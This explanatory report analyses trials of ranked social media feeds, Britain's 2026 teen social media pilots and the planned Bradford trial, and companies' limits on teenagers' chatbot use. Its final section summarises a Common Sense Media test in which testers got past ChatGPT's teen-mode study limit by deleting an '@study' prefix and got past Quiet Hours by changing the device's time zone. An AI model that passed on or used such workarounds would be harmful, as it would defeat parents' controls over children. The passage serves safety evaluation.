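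Meta and the academics described the same results differently. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted Wagner's summary that the changes "did not reduce polarization". Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist whose comments Scimex collected, objected that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had gone further and claimed there was little evidence that social media causes harmful polarisation. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes, and that they did not know why. Perhaps three months was too short, or the platforms had already been around too long, or people got their politics from many other places. These explanations have different implications for a permanent restriction, and the trial cannot show which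 is correct.

### The ranked feed changed during the trial

In 2024 a second group of researchers reported a problem with the trial's comparison group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues). After the election on 3 November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The trial was running at the time, so participants with ranked feeds were getting an emergency version of the algorithm for many weeks of the trial. The 2023 paper had not reported this.

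*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the estimated probability that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts whose keywords matched claims of voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November. Meta ended several more in December and brought some back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. So the ranked feed changed at least twice during the trial, and the published comparison averages over the different versions.

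Bagchi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the emergency measures with a separate set of Facebook data on views of news articles. Between 3 November and 8 March, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 68.8% more untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed than in the ranked feed, which means the ranked feed had 40.9% less. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of that difference.

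Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and did not affect the newest-first feed. If they had applied for the whole trial, the ranked feed without them would still have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. If they began on 3 November, they covered at most 51 of the trial's 91 days, and the difference would have been about 32%. To explain the entire gap, the measures would have had to remove nearly three quarters of the untrustworthy content from the ranked feed during those 51 days.

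The 24% is uncertain because it comes from comparing periods, with no group of users who were spared the measures. A surge of election rumours after the vote could have hidden part of their effect, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. The two studies also measured untrustworthy content differently, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any user with two or more reports for misinformation. The ranked feed probably did show people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed would have, but 41% looks too high as an estimate for Facebook's ordinary algorithm. A cleaner test would compare the two feeds over the 40 days before the election, when most of the emergency measures had presumably not begun.

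This criticism applies less to the finding on polarisation. Participants answered the attitude questions on average six weeks into the trial, around 8 November, only days after the election. For those who answered later, the measures may have made the ranked feed less provocative, which would shrink any difference between the groups. tecunningham adds that Facebook had already cut back partisan content before the trial started. If so, the algorithm the researchers removed was unusually mild from the beginning.

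The original researchers stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They replied that their results were always relative to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system could give different results. Meta told the journal that it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much among themselves. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, decided that the paper needed no correction, but he published an editorial about the problem because he wanted people who cited the paper to know of the concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims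 It Isn't Polarizing*.

The researchers are correct in their reply, but they concede a lot. Someone deciding whether to restrict ranking wants to know about the algorithm users will have next year, and a comparison with a temporary emergency version is of limited use for that. Bagchi and colleagues also warned that a company could conceivably adjust its algorithm to look good while researchers were studying it. They presented no evidence that Meta did so, and the contested election is enough to explain measures against claims of voter fraud. The weakness they identified doesn't depend on Meta's motives. Randomisation ensured that the two groups of users were alike, but Meta still controlled the feed one group was getting. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, while Meta had no obligation to register changes to its product. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique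 of research partnerships with the industry, objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

### Why a few feeds cannot stand in for all of them

Even if Meta had left its algorithm alone, the trial would still have measured what happens when a few people leave the ranked feed while nearly everyone they know stays on it. The platform had at least 208 million adult users in the United States. The 23,000 participants were about 1 in 9,000 of them, and only some participants got newest-first feeds.

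People with a newest-first feed still see their friends' posts, and many friends share things the algorithm showed them. Iyer lists this spillover among the limitations the researchers acknowledged. It makes the two groups more alike than they would be if ranking disappeared everywhere.

A trial of 23,000 scattered users cannot show how publishers would respond if everyone moved to a newest-first feed, however much data it collects. Suppose a publisher writes angry headlines because the algorithm favors posts that attract comments. It has no reason to change them when only one reader in several thousand moves. If every reader moved, angry headlines would no longer lift its posts to the top, and the publisher might tone them down. It might also start posting forty times a day, since frequent posting keeps a publisher at the top of a newest-first feed. Calmer headlines would make a universal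 restriction work better than the trial suggests, while more frequent posting would make it work worse.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an electricity grid to explain the general problem. Suppose engineers want to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, so they create surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid absorbs the extra load and nothing happens. They then create surges at many substations, and the whole grid fails, including the substations in the comparison group. In both experiments the surge and comparison groups end up the same, so the engineers would wrongly conclude that surges are harmless.

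If polarisation works like this, an individual-level trial can show no effect even when ranking has a large effect on the country. tecunningham guesses that the effect of social media as a whole is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, after allowing for their short duration, the small change in what people saw, and the friends and family whose feeds stayed the same. He calls this a rough attempt, and it's hard to see how anyone could check it. The grid argument explains why a finding of no effect is weak evidence about society, but it gives no reason to think the effect exists. Anyone who would have taken a fall in polarisation as proof should therefore treat the lack of one as at least some evidence against an effect.

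One response is to randomise larger units. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest recruiting connected chunks of a social network, so that a person's friends get the same feed as they do. The same idea is behind randomising whole school year groups in Britain in 2026. This would capture more of the influence friends have on one another. Publishers with a national audience would still have little reason to change. The trial would also need more participants for the same precision, because people within a chunk resemble one another.

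### Switching the algorithm on

The 2020 trial removed algorithmic ranking from the feeds of people who had used it for years. They may have kept opinions it had shaped, just as long-time users of the medicine chatbot would remember its answers. Researchers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such trials to asking long-time Duolingo users to stop using the language app for a week, then concluding from their unchanged fluency that the app had taught them nothing.

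*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effects of both switching a ranking algorithm on and switching it off. X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one. At the start, 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some users switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people finished the experiment.

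Among people who began with newest-first feeds, those assigned to switch the algorithm on moved towards conservative positions:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans consider important (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7).
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
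- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0).

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. These are effects of being assigned a feed, and about 85% of participants reported sticking to theirs, so the effect among compliers would be only slightly larger.

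Among people who began with the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. If removal simply reversed what the algorithm had done, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.017, and from the reported p-value we calculate an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of that size. This null result comes from the larger and more precise of the two experiments, with about 3,760 people in the group that could switch off and about 1,200 in the group that could switch on. The sizes matter because an effect can easily be significant in one group and not in the other by chance when one group is smaller.

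The accounts people followed may explain this. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the newest-first feed did. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists. As a result, their newest-first feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence remains in their newest-first feeds.

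This could explain the 2020 result, as Gauthier and colleagues propose. But Meta's trial was mainly about polarisation, and on X neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty. Seven weeks of exposure to the algorithm did change opinions about Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a removal trial can miss lasting effects on political opinions, but much weaker evidence that Meta's trial missed a lasting effect on polarisation. Feelings towards the parties can change over a short period, though. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which researchers changed affective polarisation by using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed.

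The comparison between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is also limited, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves and the researchers randomised only the feeds they got during the trial. Those who had originally chosen newest-first were older, more educated and heavier users of X for news. Reweighting the data for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they liked to control what they saw. Because the ranked feed is X's default, many of the people who switched to it in the trial had probably used it before. The experiment covered only X in 2023, and the effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. X could also have altered its algorithm halfway through, as Meta did, without the researchers knowing.

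The asymmetry between turning ranking off and turning it on affects what a regulator can learn from a removal trial. For adults who have used ranked feeds for a decade, the trial should measure the effect of turning ranking off, since a new rule would do that to them. A 13-year-old who opens a first account after the rule takes effect would never see a ranked feed, so the relevant evidence for that child is the effect of turning ranking on. A law would apply to both groups, and over the years a growing share of the people it covered would never have used a ranked feed.

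In July 2026 *Science Advances* published another removal trial from the 2020 project, which found that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and that removing such content from feeds for months did not measurably change beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a researcher who studies misinformation calls this the most rigorous answer so far, but warns that platforms may use it to clear themselves of blame. Testing whether the content had helped to form those beliefs in the first place would require a trial that starts with people who have not yet seen it, and few researchers would get permission to show it to them.

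## Britain's 2026 trials of social media limits for teenagers

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the order of posts for adults who kept using those platforms. In 2026 the British government, which was considering a social media ban for children under 16, tried stronger limits on teenagers. It asked several hundred families to limit or remove their teenagers' access for a few weeks and describe what happened.

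The UK government announced the pilots on 25 March 2026 in *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews*. For six weeks, 300 teenagers would each be assigned one of four arrangements: no access to selected apps, an hour a day on the most popular apps, a block from 9pm to 7am, or no change. Researchers would interview the teenagers and their parents before and after. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised that the pilots would "give us the evidence we need to take the next steps".

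Savanta, the market research company that ran the pilot, changed two of these features. According to its report on the 309 households that took part, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the limits lasted a month, from 2 to 31 May, instead of six weeks, and the one-hour daily limit became 15 minutes a day for each app. The overnight curfew and the removal of apps stayed as planned.

The new cap allowed 15 minutes a day on each of Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit. A teenager who used all six could therefore have 90 minutes in total, while one who used only Snapchat had 15. After the month, families in this group commonly suggested an allowance of 30 to 120 minutes instead. The one-hour limit announced in March but dropped from the pilot falls within that range, so many participants might have found it workable.

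### How families ended up in each group

On the recruitment call, Savanta explained all four groups and placed each family in the one it felt most comfortable with, rather than assigning groups at random. (According to the main text, families joined without knowing their group, which presumably means they applied before the call.) The families who picked each limit probably differed from those who picked the other limits and from the 78 households that picked no change. Many in the curfew group already had a bedtime rule for phones. Most parents in the app-removal group already used parental controls, and some believed strongly that social media harms children.

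If the curfew group reports sleeping well in June, the curfew may have helped, or these teenagers may come from families that already put phones away at nine. Interviewing the same families before the curfew starts would reveal such a habit. But it wouldn't rule out that families chose the curfew because they were about to become stricter anyway.

Some families then followed the rules of a different group because they felt unable to keep to the limit they had chosen, including some who had signed up for app removal but thought they could not enforce it. Savanta acknowledges that this blurred the differences between the groups and that the families who stayed with app removal may have been unusually willing. A randomised trial can deal with switching by comparing participants according to the group they were first assigned to, but here that comparison would still reflect the families' own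 preferences because they chose their groups.

The pilot did not monitor teenagers' devices, for ethical, safeguarding and practical reasons, so it relied entirely on what people told an interviewer. Each family could earn £100, including £20 for completing the trial. The money gave families little reason to hide a lapse, because they lost the £20 only if they both abandoned their limit and dropped out of the study. They may still have hidden lapses to please the interviewer or to feel that a difficult month had been worth it. Parents also couldn't report use they didn't know about, such as a teenager using an old phone after midnight.

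Running the trial in May also made its effects harder to isolate. Exams gave many teenagers another reason to put their phones away, and during the half-term holiday they had more free time and, by some parents' accounts, good weather. The 78 comparison households had the same exams and holiday, so they could have helped account for these influences if the researchers had measured everyone's sleep or concentration in the same way. The researchers had only interviews, so they could describe how the accounts differed but not subtract one group's change from another's.

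The teenagers' friends stayed online during the pilot. A 14-year-old without Snapchat missed plans that everyone else was making there, and to avoid explaining, some participants told their friends they were grounded. Under a ban covering all children, the friends would have to make their plans somewhere else too, so the pilot probably caused more loneliness than a ban would. Compliance may also have been easier in the pilot than it would be under a permanent ban, because parents could blame the study for the rule and several teenagers said that knowing the end date helped them get through the month.

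Even with random assignment and a good questionnaire, the groups would have been too small. For an outcome measured on a scale, Lehr's formula becomes n = 16 / d², where d is the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations. With about 77 households per group, d is 0.46, nearly three times the average effect of 0.17 in earlier trials of social media limits on adults.

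Savanta acknowledges most of these flaws and describes its findings as "exploratory rather than conclusive", but some of its wording is bolder. For example, it writes that the curfew "produced" the clearest changes in sleep and that app removal produced the largest fall in social media use, although nobody had recorded sleep or use.

### What the families reported

At the second interview, families described how well they had kept to their limit:

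| Limit | Kept to it completely | Mostly, with small changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day per app | 32 (43%) | 28 | 15 |
| Curfew, 9pm to 7am | 53 (65%) | 23 | 5 |
| All six apps removed | 51 (70%) | 19 | 3 |

**The curfew** was the easiest limit to live with. Teenagers described falling asleep sooner and waking less tired, more consistently than in the other groups, and many families kept some version of it afterwards. Parents could set it once and have it apply automatically, although some locked the whole phone by mistake, including the alarm. The curfew mostly moved social media use to other hours, with a rush of messages before nine and another look first thing in the morning. Some teenagers carried on at night with a tablet, laptop or spare phone, and others talked to friends through a games console. A 17-year-old who used the phone at night as an escape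 from mental health difficulties called the curfew "completely unfair". An average improvement in sleep could hide harm to a few teenagers like this one.

**Removing the apps** drew the strongest reactions, both good and bad. Teenagers said they concentrated better, read and drew more, and felt calmer after the first week. That first week was often miserable, with arguments and boredom. Many had their friends' contacts only on Snapchat and had never exchanged phone numbers, so moving to WhatsApp was harder than their parents expected. When parents stopped teenagers from reinstalling an app on their phones, the teenagers opened the same service in a laptop browser or on an old phone. One parent had expected less time on the phone but found that "it just transferred to other places". Some parents confiscated the spare devices or moved laptops into shared rooms.

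The 15-minute cap failed most often. Some teenagers learned to ration their minutes and spent them on messages instead of scrolling, but the cap also cut off conversations and revision videos halfway through. Teenagers constantly asked for more time, and many parents gave in. Other parents accidentally set 15 minutes for all the apps together. As a result, some families in the group had a much stricter limit than the researchers intended and others had a much looser one, so even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to any particular rule. Teenagers in this group also borrowed phones or moved to WhatsApp to keep talking, and they filled the freed time with YouTube, television and games, so their total screen time did not necessarily fall.

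The reports of workarounds are probably more trustworthy than the reports of benefits. Families who volunteered for a trial of limits might persuade themselves that everyone slept better, but they have little reason to falsely report breaking a rule. The 93 of 229 restricted households (41%) that reported changing or breaking their limit within a month are therefore best read as a minimum.

Teenagers would get around a ban differently, though. Parental controls block an app on one device, but the teenager's account still works on every other device. A ban would require the company to refuse the account, so switching to the family laptop should be less effective. Teenagers could instead lie about their age or use a virtual private network (VPN), software that can make them appear to be in another country. Participants in all four groups expected this, but nobody had a reason to try it during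 the pilot.

### A ban announced before the pilot reported

On 15 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that Britain would ban social media companies from serving children under 16. The UK government justified the ban mainly by citing public support in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the outcome of a public consultation held from March to May. Nine in ten parents backed the ban, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. The plan also included default restrictions for 16- and 17-year-olds and limits on what AI chatbots may offer children.

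The pilot report came out on 14 July, 29 days after Starmer's announcement. The researchers had completed 232 of their 307 follow-up interviews before the day of the announcement. They held the other 75 on or after that day, when families knew what the government had decided. Ministers may have seen early findings, but nobody outside government could check them before the decision.

A government doesn't have to wait for a trial. It may think that the existing evidence of harm is enough, or that parents are entitled to a rule they overwhelmingly want. The pilot could still help with details such as which workarounds to expect. But Kendall had promised in March that the pilot would supply the evidence for the next steps, and the government announced the largest of those steps in June, before any results in July. A trial can settle a policy question only if some possible result could change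 the decision, and the July results could do that only if the government was willing to reverse itself.

This pilot would probably not have changed the decision even if its results had arrived in time, because both sides already had good reasons to dismiss a result they didn't like. If families had reported no benefit from removing the apps, supporters of a ban could have correctly replied that the teenagers' friends were still online and that the teenagers could still use social media on laptops. If families had reported large benefits, opponents could have replied that the families were volunteers, that exams might have affected the results, and that the pilot took no measurements.

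Kendall responded to the report by saying that "when children spend less time on social media, the benefits are real", according to LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested*. The government also said that the results supported its plan for a ban, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026). Many families reported the benefits she listed, in sleep, concentration and time with family and friends. But her statement presents these reported benefits as an effect of the limits, a conclusion that Savanta had told readers not to draw.

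The findings also support the ban less clearly than the government suggested. App removal, the limit most like a ban, was the one families least wanted to keep in its original form. Most saw it as a useful reset but too severe for the long term, especially for older teenagers. Still, participants in every group thought a rule for everyone would be fairer than one imposed on them alone. Both sides could cite these findings, and neither finding shows whether a ban would make children healthier.

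Independent scientists were more careful. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, described the pilot as a feasibility study that showed families could live with the limits. The pilot had a control group of 78 households, although Woodward said it had none. Those households had chosen to be in the control group, so it could not replace a randomised one. Pete Etchells, a psychologist who sits on the government's expert panel, called the study "one part of the puzzle".

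Woodward also noticed that the government proposed a different curfew from the one it had tested. The curfew it announced in July for 16- and 17-year-olds would run from midnight to 6am by default, and teenagers could switch it off. In the pilot, the curfew started at 9pm and parents held the passcode. Only 109 of the 309 participants were 16 or 17. If they were spread evenly across the groups, fewer than 30 of them tried any curfew.

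In its full response to the consultation, the UK government promised to "keep testing what works". Later evidence could therefore change the details, but some tests are harder once a ban is in force, because there are no longer unrestricted children to compare with.

Australia has gone further than Britain, banning social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025. An early evaluation by researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, published in *The BMJ* in June 2026 and summarised by LBC, found that eight in ten young people still had access in the months after the ban began. The researchers reported "insufficient evidence of any substantive early effects" and suggested that the full impact might not be clear for a decade. Their study was small, and a ban that most teenagers get around could look ineffective whether or not social media harms them. If only one in five lost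 access, the inverse-square rule implies that a study would need 25 times as many people to detect a benefit as it would under full compliance. Kendall argues that stricter age checks will make the British ban stronger. That may be right, and if so, Australia's first year is better evidence of how a ban can fail to take hold than of what an enforced ban would do.

### What happens when researchers ask adults to cut back

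The evidence on adults is much better, because researchers have repeatedly assigned limits to them at random. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles in which researchers told some of the 5,544 participants to limit or give up social media. The restriction improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.27), enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 57th percentile.

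This rules out the claim that cutting back had no effect, on average, on the people in these trials. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own well-being, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better. Burnell and colleagues called their result "only weak support" for restricting social media. The participants were all students or other adults, with an average age of 23, so none of the trials covered the children who would lose access under Britain's ban.

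Other reviews give somewhat different answers. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 people and found that cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.41). Nearly half the variation between those trials reflected real differences in the effect, which suggests that cutting back helps much more in some groups or conditions than in others. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review which found that giving up the platforms entirely made people feel neither better nor worse. *Teen social media bans spread despite limited evidence* (Courthouse News) reports on a fourth review, of experimental studies, which found little direct evidence that bans improve teenagers' well-being.

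Four experiments published in *Clinical Psychological Science* in 2026 show how much these results depend on whether people comply. Researchers at Carleton University in Canada wanted to repeat an influential 2018 experiment in which students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each per day for three weeks. Those students became less lonely, and the ones who were most depressed at the start became less depressed.

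The first three Carleton experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 and asked randomly chosen groups to limit their social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants sent weekly screenshots of their phone's usage record, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory. One experiment included a group with a generous cap of three hours a day, to check whether tracking screen time alone improved well-being.

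Of the 346 participants in the time-limit groups who sent later data, only 10% stayed under the 30-minute limit in even one week, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half the participants did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and two people met it every day. The restricted groups did not end up with better well-being than the comparison groups in any of the four experiments.

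These results show that telling young adults to use social media less doesn't do much for them, but they are very weak evidence about what would happen if young adults did use it less. Participants began at nearly three hours a day, so keeping to a 30-minute cap meant cutting about 150 minutes. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants in the first three experiments cut only about 12 to 29 minutes. If well-being improves in proportion to the minutes cut, these experiments would have produced between a twelfth and a fifth of the full effect. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size, detecting this smaller effect would take roughly 27 to 156 times as many people as detecting the full one.

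This may also explain part of the difference from 2018. Dolan notes that students in the earlier experiments used social media for only about an hour a day to begin with. A 30-minute cap therefore required them to give up half of their use, while the later participants had to give up five-sixths.

The screenshots also cast some doubt on the British families' answers. In the household pilot, 43% of those with the 15-minute cap said they had kept to it completely for a month. Compliance should have been higher in Britain than in the Canadian study, because British parents had passcodes and the Canadian researchers could only make requests. But without any record of use, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the passcodes and how much to what people were willing to tell an interviewer.

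### The Bradford trial

A much stronger test is planned in Bradford, in the north of England. The In Real Life (IRL) Trial will randomly assign a social media limit to pupils aged 12 to 15 and use an app to enforce it. The March announcement described ten schools and about 4,000 pupils, while the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), lists 10 to 12 schools and a target of 4,500 pupils. As of 9 July 2026, the trial had not begun recruiting. The researchers planned to enrol the first pupils on 7 September 2026 and to finish by 31 May 2027.

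For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in the restricted groups to a total of one hour a day on a list of social media apps, with no access between 9pm and 7am. Pupils in the comparison groups will install the same app, but it will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils will report on a standard questionnaire at the start and after six weeks. The researchers will also measure depression and general well-being, and interview about 30 restricted pupils during the final week and again six months later.

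The researchers will randomise whole school year groups, with at least one restricted year and one unrestricted year in each school. A 13-year-old who loses Snapchat in the evening will therefore lose it along with many classmates, which deals with the main social problem of the household pilot. Year groups also resemble the connected chunks of a network that Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommended for social media research. Some friends will still be unrestricted, because they are in another year, go to another school or decline to take part.

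Randomising year groups has a cost in precision, because pupils in the same year resemble one another. They share teachers, friendships and the occasional outbreak of bullying, so the second pupil's answer tells the researchers partly what they have already learned from the first. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of pupils in each year group, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two pupils from the same year group are on the outcome. An r of 0 means they are no more alike than any two pupils in the trial. If r is 1, all pupils in a year group give the same answer, so surveying all of them provides no more information than surveying one.

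The formula comes from adding up the chance variation in the pupils' scores. If each score has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the total of m independent scores has variance mσ². If each pair of scores instead has correlation r, the variation that pupils share adds m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing the new variance by mσ² gives 1 + (m − 1)r.

If each year group has 130 pupils and r is 0.02 (an illustrative value), the penalty is 1 + 129 × 0.02, or 3.58. Even with this small correlation, 4,000 pupils provide only as much information as about 1,100 pupils randomised individually.

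Recruiting more pupils from the same year groups would barely help. As m grows, each year group's contribution approaches a ceiling of 1/r, or 50 independent pupils, so the 31 year groups in this example could never be equivalent to more than about 1,550 independent pupils. To exceed that limit, the researchers would need more year groups, which in practice means more schools.

With about 560 effective pupils on each side, Lehr's formula gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Without the penalty it could have detected 0.09. By coincidence, 0.17 is the average effect on well-being that Burnell and colleagues found in adults. If the trial instead finds no difference at all, its 95% interval will run to about 0.12 either side of zero. That would exclude an effect on pupils' anxiety as large as the adult average, but not one half that size. (The real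 trial may do better than this, because it compares years within the same school and measures each pupil's anxiety beforehand, and both can remove some of the variation.)

The Bradford trial therefore has a reasonable chance of settling, in the narrow sense, whether this limit modestly reduces anxiety within six weeks. It can do far less to settle whether the limit reduces the rare and severe harms that worry many parents, such as sexual exploitation. Like overdoses in a small trial of the medicine chatbot, these harms are too rare for a trial of this size to measure well.

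Measuring use with an app is much better than asking pupils about it. The app will also limit internet browsers, which were one of the ways teenagers in the household pilot got around their limits. But it cannot record laptop use, so if restricted pupils switch to laptops, it will overstate how much they have cut back. The anxiety questionnaire avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on tracking use. However, pupils will know whether their apps are limited, and this may affect their answers.

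The trial also tests a milder limit than the ban Britain has chosen. If an hour a day and a curfew reduce anxiety, supporters of the ban can say that removing social media would help more, while opponents can say that the milder limit is enough. If the limit makes no difference, supporters can say that an hour a day was still too much. Like the 2020 trial of newest-first feeds, this one cannot show how a limit affects children who have never had an account.

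The ban may interfere with the trial. The government intends to have it in force by spring 2027, and the researchers plan to enrol pupils until 31 March, so the last year groups would finish their six weeks in mid-May. Every pupil in the trial is young enough for the ban to apply. If the ban begins before those year groups finish, and companies enforce it, the comparison pupils will lose their accounts too, and the difference the trial was designed to measure will shrink or disappear.

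## Limits on teenagers' use of AI chatbots

Britain's planned rules for children also limit what AI chatbots may offer them, but some chatbot companies had already imposed limits. The effects of these limits are harder to observe than those of a social media ban, because friends notice when a teenager stops using Snapchat, but nobody else takes part in a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

### Three restrictions and the reasons for them

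Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters played by an AI model. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Teenagers would first have two hours of chat a day, then progressively less. The company planned to let them make videos and stories with the characters instead (Neowin, *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*).

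Character.AI said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Testing the content controls cannot show how the conversations themselves affect teenagers.

In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its own AI characters worldwide. The pause applied to users who had given a teenage birthday and to those Meta's software suspected of being teenagers. Both groups could still use Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it was building a new version of the characters and wanted its promised parental controls to apply to that version. The pause would last until the new version was ready, regardless of how teenagers fared without the characters.

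OpenAI preferred limits to a ban. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compared keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a teen mode that switches on automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The mode limits sexual, violent and self-harm content, and OpenAI's rules for it forbid romantic language and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT at set hours, schedule a tutoring mode, and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

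### What the companies can measure

Character.AI and Meta can count the chats that stopped, but this only confirms that they cut off access. Character.AI has a natural comparison group because 18-year-olds kept open-ended chat when 17-year-olds lost it. If the company had surveyed both groups about mood and sleep before and after 25 November, it could have made a difference-in-differences estimate. It would have needed a survey because a 17-year-old who leaves the app stops producing data there.

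OpenAI had promised to publish what it learned, and on 7 October it shared what it called early progress in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% of them talked to it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Two percent of a million teenage users would be 20,000 people, and a low average does not show how they are doing.

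OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Many of them might have done so without the reminder. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could withhold it from a random half of the conversations that would normally trigger it and compare how soon teenagers pause or leave in each half.

OpenAI had a similar opportunity to test the teen mode as a whole. It released the mode gradually, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not expect it to be fully available in Australia until 8 September, three weeks after the launch. If OpenAI had chosen at random which accounts got the mode first, the accounts still waiting for it would have been a comparison group with almost no extra effort.

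### Common Sense Media's test

On the day OpenAI's figures came out, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, published a test of the teen mode and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT between 13 July and 17 August, just before the launch. Between 25 August and 28 September it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, now in teen mode. *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's report, says that the testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch.

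Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play the testers requested, before and after the launch. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians who reviewed its answers judged much of the content sound. For example, it told a 13-year-old persona with an eating disorder that her near-fainting and fluttering heartbeat were signs of physical danger and that she should tell her mother and see a doctor.

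The study limits were much weaker. During the hours a parent has set aside for tutoring, ChatGPT adds "@study" to the start of each message, but a teenager can delete it. When testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT altogether, worked until a tester changed the device's time zone.

To test responses to a crisis, the institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. These are the results for those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

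| What ChatGPT's response did | Before the teen mode | In the teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
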